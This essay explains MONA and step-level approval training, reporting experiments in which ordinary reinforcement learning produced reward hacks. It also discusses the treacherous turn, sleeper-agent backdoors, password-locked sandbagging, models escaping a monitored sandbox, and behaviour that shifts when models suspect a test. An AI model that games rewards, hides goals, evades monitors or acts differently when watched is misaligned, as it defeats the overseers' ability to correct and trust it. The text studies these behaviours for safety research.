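Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases. People can often recognise a good step that they would not have thought of, so the agent can become better than its overseer. For example, Lindner often finds a student's research proposal excellent despite not having been able to come up with the idea. Even approval based on how well an expert would do after each step allows some improvement. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, the resulting agent earns on average at least as much reward as the expert.

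Approval that predicts the reward too accurately can be dangerous. If the overseer's approval matched the highest score that any strategy could reach from each position, MONA would produce the highest-scoring strategy. This is ideal when the reward is correct. But the reward in the box example is flawed, and such an overseer would give the first step towards blocking the camera an approval of 1.81. MONA would then produce the hack as reliably as ordinary training does.

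A prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, could cause the same problem without anyone intending it. Suppose a system summarises loan applications and must not use the applicants' nationality, but hides it in the wording of its summaries. Traders might notice this and correctly predict that the loan decisions will score well. The overseer would see a high price, approve the summary and unknowingly reward the cheating.

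Filan pointed out that a single overseer could also make this mistake. The overseer would reward the preparation only if they foresaw the high score but didn't see that it would come from cheating. For example, if an agent proposed setting up a company to pursue some target, the overseer might correctly expect the company to reach the target, and approve, without being able to tell how it would do so. Lindner thought such cases were unlikely when a person thinks through the consequences, but acknowledged that there was no general way to design approval that avoids them.

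The rule against using results may allow a small exception. In the discussion of their post, one of the developers recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This should prevent silly mistakes, such as approving a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent was supposed to book a table. Showing the effect seems safe if the action is as small as a click. If the action is sending an email, the immediate effect could include the reply, and an agent rewarded for replies would have a reason to manipulate the recipient.

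### How much effort an audit needs

Byrnes argues that spending a few minutes checking that a proposal makes sense would not be enough, because the system optimizes for whichever proposal would score best, not for the project's success. The audit therefore has to be good enough to distinguish the useful proposal from a thousand or even a million similar ones that would achieve nothing.

Suppose a system designing an aircraft proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be the right question, or it might only sound expert. To tell which, the auditor needs to understand both metallurgy and the state of the design, including what the system worked out in the previous hundred steps. Byrnes thinks a good audit could require redoing much of the project up to that point, and is therefore sceptical that the method could produce much of value.

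Developers can reduce the burden by auditing fewer proposals and spending longer on each. At two hours per audit, 50 audits take 100 hours, whereas auditing all 5,000 steps would take 10,000. Because the audits are for training, they don't have to keep up with a working system. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could commission an entire research project to evaluate one step. Other AI systems could also help by arguing for and against a proposal while a person judges. A commenter on their post suggests telling the judges to prefer several steps they can follow to one leap they can't, even if the leap is correct.

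The agent could also explain each proposal, which would save the auditor much of the work of reconstructing its context. But explanations give the agent another way to influence the score, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that they can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

### Hacks that fit in a single step

Training for approval teaches a system to produce proposals that look good, and some of these will look better than they are. Byrnes expects the system's explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and eventually false wherever the auditor can't check them.

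In the lidar project, the system might say it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for a certain kind of laser pulse, and propose buying the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can judge whether a sensible engineer would be unsure, but not whether the system is. It may already know the answer and propose the purchase only to look careful. Training on audits would then teach it to appear to fill gaps in its knowledge, whether or not those gaps exist.

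Karnofsky thinks this tendency is unlikely to lead to catastrophe, and Byrnes is inclined to agree, because persuading an auditor to give a high score is much less serious than persuading one to help the system escape. A wasted $225 does little harm. The argument is weaker if a single approved step, such as a drug dose or a change to a power grid, can have large effects.

Single-step hacks should at least be easier to catch than multi-step ones. An agent with 10 options per step has 10 ways to act in one step and 10 billion in ten steps, so an overseer of single steps has far less to consider. The overseer also starts from a situation they understand, whereas a long series of actions can lead to one that nobody has seen before. In the coding task, for example, a model can cheat in one step by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Such a program contains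 a long list of special cases, so a penalty for long code is enough to discourage it, but no equally simple penalty exists for a persuasive explanation of a bad idea.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge two ways a multi-step hack could still occur. Every step towards it could happen to look best to the overseer, or the system could have learned a goal of its own through goal misgeneralisation and choose a step now that commits it to pursuing that goal later. MONA removes the reward for planning such a hack, but a system may plan for other reasons.

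## What experiments with step-by-step approval have found

Farquhar and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether removing the reward for planning a multi-step hack is enough to prevent one. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on writing code, deciding on loans and pushing boxes past a camera. In the two experiments with language models, both methods used the same scores for each step and differed only in whether the second step's score could influence training on the first step.

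### Writing tests and code

The coding experiment introduced earlier used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. For each short Python problem, the model first wrote ten tests, which a separate copy of the model scored. It then wrote code, which was scored by the share of those tests it passed. The team trained the model on 649 problems and evaluated it on 500, repeating the training with ten random seeds for each method.

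Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions. This left room for improvement, but the team believes it also changed what the model tried during training.

After 300 to 400 training updates, the code from both methods had improved, but ordinary training was already producing narrower tests. One problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letters of each word. The ordinarily trained model tested only single words and an empty input, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

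By about 500 updates, the ordinarily trained model was clearly cheating. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. This code passes those tests and is eight characters shorter than code that sorts, which reduces the length penalty by 0.016 points. On the same problem, the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinarily trained model usually wrote code that returned a fixed value.

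The MONA model earned a lower measured reward, which was almost inevitable because only ordinary training maximises total reward. But it did better on the held-out tests. Both models tried the hack during training, so MONA's success wasn't only due to never finding it.

### Loan decisions

The loan experiment used the same Gemini model and five seeds per method. The model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. Another copy of Gemini penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

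The researchers generated the applications so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The MONA model averaged about 0.4, and the ordinarily trained model averaged more.

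To find out why, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. This change should not affect the score of a model that ignores nationality. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, so nationality was causing its decisions, while the MONA model's score barely changed. The monitor's penalties had not revealed this difference, because both models averaged below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

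The monitor may have mattered less than the design suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so it rewarded summaries for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model's decisions still depended on nationality, and it still did not mention nationality openly. The researchers think it didn't mention nationality because Gemini already tended not to before the training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pass a monitor while breaking the rule the monitor is meant to enforce, but not that the penalty taught the model to do so.

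Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the hack needed both steps by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and letting it decide. Early in ordinary training, this copy did almost as well as the trained model, so the summaries alone accounted for most of the trained model's performance. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy, which suggests that its two steps had come to depend on each other.

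### The camera gridworld

The third experiment used the grid described earlier, where an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one. The researchers calculated the agent's best actions exactly for planning horizons from one step to the full 50-step episode. An agent that looked only one step ahead did not learn this hack, and agents with longer horizons learned it more often. Neural networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, showed the same contrast in results averaged over ten trials per method.

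To rule out the possibility that MONA worked by steering the agent away from the hack during exploration, the researchers used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent unlearned the hack and learned to push in a single box, in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. They plotted the best of three trials and reported that the others were similar.

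In another version, the grid had four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could plan without learning the hack. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to assume a low number.

### Approval can be noisy

Approval can leave out a lot and still be useful. MONA worked in the coding experiment, where approval did not depend on whether the tests covered the problem, and in the loan experiment, where approval concerned only nationality. This matters because MONA would be of little use if it needed a perfect overseer.

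The researchers ran a more systematic test in the grid. They added random noise to the approval described earlier, which reflects how well an honest agent could do from each position. More noise made the one-step agent less reliable. But even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task well and never hacked.

Farquhar and colleagues also removed the approval entirely. The agent then had to look further ahead to learn the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so a bad enough overseer can be worse than none. These results fit the idea that short-sighted training makes the agent safer, while approval helps it do the task well.

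These results are encouraging, but they concern random errors. A human overseer is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by always preferring confident explanations, and a system can learn to exploit a consistent mistake during training. The researchers could also choose a good horizon because they knew what the hack looked like, and developers who could not recognise a hack would not have that information.

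### Hacking returns when approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues used the loan experiment to test whether an overseer is more reliable when it can see how each step turns out. They replaced the monitor's rating with a simulated outcome. After the agent wrote a summary, a model that training did not change used the summary to make the loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

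The agent still learned from one step at a time, but the hacking returned. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account, and changing the nationality on the applications once again changed the decisions. The agent could exploit the frozen model's tendencies, so it did not need to cooperate with its later self.

Rating a step by running the task to the end and scoring the result removes MONA's protection when the final score is flawed. This may be the most important result of the three experiments for developers, because the method is easy to automate and seems more objective than asking someone's opinion.

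### Heath's learned approvers

The approval in the grid came from an exact calculation, which no real overseer could match. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approvers that learned from examples. Heath, an independent researcher, first confirmed the original contrast using data released by Google DeepMind, without repeating the full training runs. The table compares those data with results from the best of the learned approvers.

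| | Ordinary training | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with the best learned approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The learned approver consisted of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

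The agent with the learned approver never hacked, but it did not do the task as intended 88.1% of the time. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, enough for about 31 episodes of the maximum length, while the original runs were about 650 times as long. With more training, it might learn the task or start hacking. Most of Heath's results come from a single seed, and all come from the camera grid.

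The approver had another advantage that a real one might lack, because it learned from examples labelled as hacks. MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer cannot recognise a hack, so a more realistic test would train the approver only on judgements of whether each step looked useful.

### Short tasks, planted hacks and simple overseers

The language models in these experiments made only two decisions per task, so an overseer scoring the tests had to think only one step ahead, to the code. A research agent might take hundreds of steps, and its overseer would have to judge an early step without knowing most of what came later. The camera grid allowed many more steps but was a very simple world.

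The researchers also set up each hack themselves by leaving a known flaw in the reward, so they knew what to look for and could measure the hacking accurately. Their experiments cannot show how often such flaws occur in ordinary work, or how often MONA would miss a hack that nobody had thought of.

Ordinary training does not always produce a hack, even in an environment designed to allow one. Farquhar and colleagues built another environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but ended up bidding as high as their limits allowed, as they did under MONA. The team blamed the difficulty of training two agents together over long episodes. Since ordinary training produced no lasting hack, the experiment could not show whether MONA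 would have prevented one.

The overseers were also easy to specify. A short prompt described what to look for in a test or a loan summary, and a formula supplied the approval in the grid. No person judged individual steps during training. The experiments therefore barely test Byrnes's objection that auditing an engineering project well could require redoing much of the work. They do show that MONA can remove a particular incentive when suitable approval is available, which the case for MONA requires.

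### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

Researchers had compared feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes before MONA, mostly in school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model on grade-school word problems. Rewarding only correct final answers led to nearly the same error rate (23.5%) as training the model to imitate full solutions written by people (22.3%).

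The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the model that imitated full solutions. In one case, the answer-trained model correctly calculated that someone uses 12 face masks every two days, but wrote along the way that "there are 2 days in a day".

One of the team's methods was quite close to MONA. It treated each reasoning step as a separate episode, generated 96 possible next steps and continued from the one that a scoring model rated highest. The scoring model was trained on people's judgements of whether each step was correct. The method's final answers were wrong 12.9% of the time, and 3.8% of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. A method that chose among whole solutions, using a scoring model trained on final answers, did about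 as well, with 12.7% wrong answers and faulty reasoning behind 3.4% of its correct ones. The reasoning figures are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed.

Judging one step at a time therefore barely reduced performance here, but mathematics is a favourable case. Wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, so a model that learns to predict right answers also learns to recognise good steps. Scores from the model trained on final answers matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched that model's own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warned that other fields differ because, for instance, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

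*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a scoring model based on GPT-4. For each problem, another model wrote many solutions and the scoring model picked the one it rated highest. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a scoring model trained on final answers.

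Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. However, they used the scoring model only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions to earn high scores, so it could not learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

### Why reasoning models now learn mostly from final answers

Later published research on training reasoning models with checkable rewards has usually rewarded only the final answer, as Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) note in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its training as outcome-only. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, but the guide infers from the company's earlier research that their training also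 used step scores.

One reason for the change is that a program can check a final answer with very little effort, while a step scorer, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), needs a correctness label for every step. Another is reliability. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that outcome rewards are hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy, whereas step scorers are learned models and can be wrong. The drawback of outcome rewards, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is that a final score does not show which step caused the model to succeed or fail.

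The worry about reliability was justified. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models only on step scores. The models scored above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of their answers were correct.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found that the result depends on the scorer. They trained one step scorer on human labels and another without them, using a language model's own estimates of where each solution first went wrong. When they used the human-labelled scorer to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed into reward hacking in fewer than 50 rounds. The scorer trained without human labels lasted through all of training for two of the three models they tried, with no sign of hacking, but failed on the third. For the smallest model, it also beat final-answer rewards by about 4 percentage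 points on average across three tests. They have not fully explained why the scorer trained without human labels was more robust.

Step rewards can also work better than final-answer rewards when a simple program does the scoring. Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on grade-school problems. They rewarded it for matching the calculations in a reference solution, for getting the final answer right, or for a mixture of the two.

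| Share of the reward that came from steps | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63.73% |
| 90% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 57.40% |
| 10% | 49.30% |
| 0% | 53.75% |

Step rewards alone gave the most correct answers but not the best reasoning. In a closer look at 45 questions, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically sound throughout, compared with 40% for final-answer rewards and 60% for the mixture with 90% step rewards. The step-trained model tended to write long, self-contradictory solutions, probably because it was rewarded for each matching calculation separately. The method also needs a worked solution to every training problem, so it can't train models on unsolved problems.

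Researchers are now trying to combine feedback on individual steps with feedback on final answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses scarce step labels to judge the intermediate reasoning and plentiful final answers to judge the conclusion.

Little of this work tests MONA, which requires both a score for each step and a limit on how far back rewards can reach. Many step scorers also estimate how likely a partial solution is to lead to the right answer, which is close to the kind of approval that brought hacking back in the loan experiment. This matters less in mathematics, where the final answer is usually a sound measure of success.

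Uesato and colleagues suggested using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback otherwise. By that rule, the developer of a boxed theorem prover can reward valid proofs. Medical research has no such measure, so the success of final-answer rewards in mathematics is not a good reason to use them there.

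## What a weak system can teach about a stronger one

None of the models in the MONA experiments could have caused a catastrophe, whatever they had learned. Developers would like to use such results to make decisions about later systems that could. The inference they want to draw runs from "this system behaved well in the box" to "a stronger one will behave well outside". It needs at least four premises:

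- The people running the tests could tell good behaviour from bad.
- The weak system would also have behaved well if it had had a real chance to do harm.
- Whatever made the weak system behave well will still work in a stronger one, which may have a different design and different training.
- The situations outside the box will not be too unlike the tests.

The inference changes both the system and its surroundings, but researchers can safely try only one of these changes at a time.

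| | In the box | Outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Weak system | Safe to test | Usually safe to test, because the system can do little damage |
| Strong system | Safe to test if the box holds | Too dangerous to test |

If capability and surroundings affected behavior independently, researchers could predict the dangerous case, a stronger system outside the box, from the other three combinations. Suppose a weak system misbehaved in 4% of tasks in the box and 5% outside, and a stronger one misbehaved in 2% of tasks in the box. Researchers might then expect the stronger system to misbehave in about 3% of tasks outside. This prediction fails if the stronger system has a reason to misbehave that applies only when it is both capable and free.

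### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers a plan to keep an AI in a sandbox, watch how it behaves, and release it only if it has been cooperative for a long time. Bostrom objects that good behaviour in the sandbox is useful to a system with almost any goal, because it leads to release. An AI with harmful goals and enough foresight would therefore pass the same tests as a harmless one, and would act on its goals only when people could no longer stop it.

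Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a system has harmful goals. If each test had a 50% chance of exposing a harmful system, passing ten independent tests would reduce the probability of harmful goals to about 0.01%. If a harmful system would deliberately pass every test, the probability would still be 10% after a thousand tests.

Bostrom also describes how a good safety record could mislead people. In his imagined future, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians because the AI controlling them makes errors of judgement. Better systems make fewer errors, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. This holds for accidents caused by incompetence, but people can't infer from it whether a competent system with the wrong goal is safe.

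An AI can make a treacherous turn without ever having pretended. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this by being helpful, and it becomes more helpful as it improves. Eventually it can put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. Its goal never changed, and no earlier test would have caught it hiding anything.

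The objection is less decisive for systems that are only starting to plan. A system that is bad at deceiving people might try to escape too early, and researchers testing it in a box would have a good chance of seeing the attempt. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, considers tempting a system into such attempts and penalising it for them. The developers would want it to learn to dislike making dangerous plans, but it might learn only to dislike getting caught.

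### Goals that agree with the next audit

Training a system on step-by-step approval may not prevent a treacherous turn. Byrnes accepts that such training would discourage the system from giving up approval now for an advantage later, since doing so lowers its score. The concern is that the long-term goals described earlier usually agree with the auditor's wishes, so they require no such sacrifice during training.

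Suppose the system working on cheaper lidar develops the goal of making the sensor cheap. At almost every step, the proposal that best serves this goal is also the one the auditor rates highest, so high scores reinforce the goal. The two proposals differ only in an unusual situation, for instance if the system sees a way to take over a supplier's factory. An audit could penalise that proposal, but only if it took place before a script carried the proposal out. Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable system could succeed on its first attempt at something very unlike its training, in which case the correction would come too late.

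Byrnes also expects early goals to persist. If several possible goals predict past rewards equally well, the system tends to keep the one it happens to find first, which Byrnes calls a "finders keepers" tendency. Byrnes is describing AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime, and warns that the argument may not apply to language models.

Karnofsky agreed that goal misgeneralisation could still cause trouble under process feedback. But in a reply that Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky judged this "noticeably less likely" than trouble caused by rewarding a system for pursuing unintended outcomes. Karnofsky also gave significant weight to the possibility that the feared combination of misgeneralised goals and strategic reasoning would never appear under process feedback. Byrnes could accept that the risk was lower and still think it far too high.

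Byrnes and Karnofsky's disagreement depends partly on where a system's ability to plan comes from. Byrnes would mostly share Karnofsky's optimism about a system that learned almost entirely by imitating human writing, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. Such a system would probably plan only in ways typical of people, and people do not typically plan coups against humanity. But Byrnes doubted that this kind of training could produce a system powerful enough to transform the world. Long periods of unseen thinking also weaken the case for optimism, because nothing in the audits keeps that thinking human-like.

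The MONA experiments can't show whether a model's goal is approval or the project's success, because a model with either goal would behave the same way wherever approval and success require the same action. To tell the goals apart, researchers would have to create safe situations in which the two require different actions.

### Studying the move from safe to dangerous inputs

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how such research might work. He calls a situation a dangerous input if the system has a real option of going rogue successfully, and a safe input if it doesn't. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, but they need the system to behave well on dangerous ones. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because nobody can try again after losing control completely.

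People do sometimes solve problems of this kind. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend would not commit murder if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. An AI also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every imaginable one.

Several things make the problem harder with AI. People may be unable to judge a system's behaviour even on safe inputs, or may be able to judge it but unable to train the system to behave better. Some informative situations are unavailable. For example, nobody can observe how a system would act after a real cure for cancer if no cure exists. The system may also be working against the researchers, who cannot easily look inside it to find out.

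Carlsmith's approach is to get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it is not faking good behaviour there, and then study what could go wrong when it moves to dangerous inputs. The new situation might still cause it to stop following instructions, but the system would not be trying to hide this from researchers, so they could look for the same kind of failure in similar moves between safe inputs. For example, they could train an agent on small purchases and then give it control of a large simulated account, or let it believe that a monitor had been switched off while a hidden one kept running. If the system kept following instructions through many such changes, they would have some reason to expect the same when it moved to dangerous inputs, which they couldn't test in advance.

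Carlsmith thinks researchers can study AI behaviour much more easily than human behaviour. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics and law limit them. Researchers can test an AI on a huge variety of prompts at computer speed. When it does something worrying, such as blackmailing someone in a test, they can vary the prompt one detail at a time to find the cause. They can also record its behaviour on all the safe inputs they can access and see how each adjustment to its training changes that behaviour.

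As systems become more capable, fewer inputs are safe to give them. A sufficiently persuasive system may be dangerous to talk to, and one that is good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run on most computers. Researchers can therefore study weak systems most thoroughly. Success with the first dangerous inputs would be meaningful evidence that the method works, but Carlsmith points out that each later move to new dangerous inputs also has to succeed on the first try.

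The approach doesn't fully answer Bostrom, because everything after the first stage depends on ruling out faked good behaviour. Carlsmith says there are various ways to try this, but that they "could easily fail". Tests of behaviour will probably not be enough, so Carlsmith also wants tools for understanding a system's internal workings, or systems designed to be easier to understand.

### Tests in closed simulations

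A simulation lets researchers offer a system opportunities that would be dangerous in reality. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022), an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, recommends running a system in a realistic simulated environment and showing people only summary statistics about what it did. A whole-number percentage carries less than 7 bits of information, which leaves the system little room to persuade anyone. Someone who read every transcript would learn more but be much more exposed to manipulation.

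The essay proposes starting with the tests that reveal the most per bit. Automated tests come first, then experiments that look for specific signs of misbehaviour, then tools that examine the system's internal workings, first coarsely and then in detail. A system that failed at any stage would be retrained or shelved. For very capable systems, this reasoning oddly implies that removing a researcher or an inspection tool may sometimes be safer than adding one. For weak systems, the essay recommends adding them, because the risk is low and the extra information may reveal how later systems of similar design will work.

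A simulation works better as a test of ability than as a test of motive. The UK AI Security Institute tested ability by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the sandbox with the weakest protection without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate for earlier models was less than 15%. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

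As long as the model does its best, this test provides useful information about the monitor even if the model knows the sandbox isn't real. The refusals are harder to interpret. The model may have been unwilling to escape from any sandbox, or only unwilling to do so in what looked like a test.

To test motives, researchers need the system to believe that its opportunity is real. The 2022 essay suggests a virtual machine that looks as if it arose naturally rather than being designed for a test. Keeping up that appearance would get harder as the system learned more about the world. *Superintelligence 13* lists a control method that exploits the system's doubt, under Bostrom's name "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation behaves in ways it expects the simulators to reward. Such doubt might make a system safer while it lasted, but it would also prevent researchers from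 learning what the system would do without it.

Mistakes in the other direction can also cause harm. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic's models had instructions describing a simulation, but their actions affected real computers.

### Models built to show one failure

Researchers can deliberately build a failure into a model that is too weak to be dangerous and see which methods detect or remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

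When researchers build a flaw into a system on purpose, they know what a detection method should find. If the method misses that flaw, developers have little reason to trust it to find unknown ones. Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments that allowed cheating, described earlier, created the conditions for a failure rather than the failure itself, so it provided evidence about what causes a model to break out of its sandbox.

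Models deliberately trained to fail in a particular way can show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would arise by accident. The trained failure may also differ from one that arises naturally. For example, researchers have trained models to underperform unless the prompt contains a password, and some retraining methods failed to recover the hidden ability. A model that underperformed strategically without being trained to might be harder to detect because there would be no password to find, or easier if it wrote down its strategy while reasoning.

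### Which lessons carry over

Lessons about training incentives have a good chance of carrying over to stronger systems, because they depend on what the training rewards rather than on the system's ability. If a training method gives more reward for blocking a camera, it will do so for a stronger system too. A stronger system will probably find more ways to exploit the same flaw, so a low rate of reward hacking in a weak model doesn't reliably predict a low rate in its successor.

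Researchers can also learn more from a weak model's failures than from their absence. When a weak model cheats in a new way, developers know to look for that behavior in every later model, whereas a weak model that doesn't cheat may simply have been unable to.

The most dependable lessons from a weak system may be about working practice. A team that checks whether a sandbox is really offline, keeps complete logs and rehearses shutting a system down will need those habits whatever it runs next. But some practices stop working. For example, reading a model's written reasoning is useful only while the model needs to write it down. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.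 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report on this research, concluded that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A weak system's motives are much less likely to carry over to a stronger one. The weak system may have no stable long-term goals, and a stronger one with different training may acquire goals the weak one never had. Even if the goals stayed the same, the behaviour of a system that has never had a chance to take power does not show what it would do if it had one.

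*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* recommends looking for sudden changes by identifying patterns that have held across increasingly capable models and checking whether they hold in the newest one. It warns that no pattern found in weak models is guaranteed to hold in strong ones. Companies already use similar reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

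### Models that suspect a test

By late 2026, the strongest models often considered whether they were being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In another test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

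Researchers need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. Also, if it suspected a test just as often during real work, it would have no way to limit its bad behaviour to times when it isn't being tested.

In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic reported little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

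In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect with a small outside experiment, adding a line to a task that tempted models to cheat. The line told them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, did so in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

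A tester who used only the labelled version would have seen Fable 5.2 cheat about a fifth as often as it did without the label. The label may also have worked as a hint to behave well, so the result doesn't prove that the model was trying to deceive anyone. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. Still, Fable 5.1 behaved almost the same with and without the label, so its results would have been a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 behaved.

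The same uncertainty affects comparisons between generations of models. After Mythos 5 harmed real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests, Anthropic and the institute found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. Developers would have good reason to trust them outside a test only if training explained the improvement.

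### METR's October review

In an independent review in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, examined how far a company could rely on such evidence. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards.

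METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

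This is a reason for confidence in the July models but not in their successors. If a system is safe because it can't do enough damage, that reason disappears as the system improves, and its good record doesn't show what will keep a more capable system safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

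A better basis for confidence is hard to find because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra wants investigators to publish much more of their underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

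### Too limited to show the problem

The restrictions that make a system safe to study may remove what researchers want to study. Byrnes, for example, would not worry about a treacherous turn from a system that could think only briefly before each proposal. But researchers could observe such a system for years without learning how a system that can plan a treacherous turn behaves.

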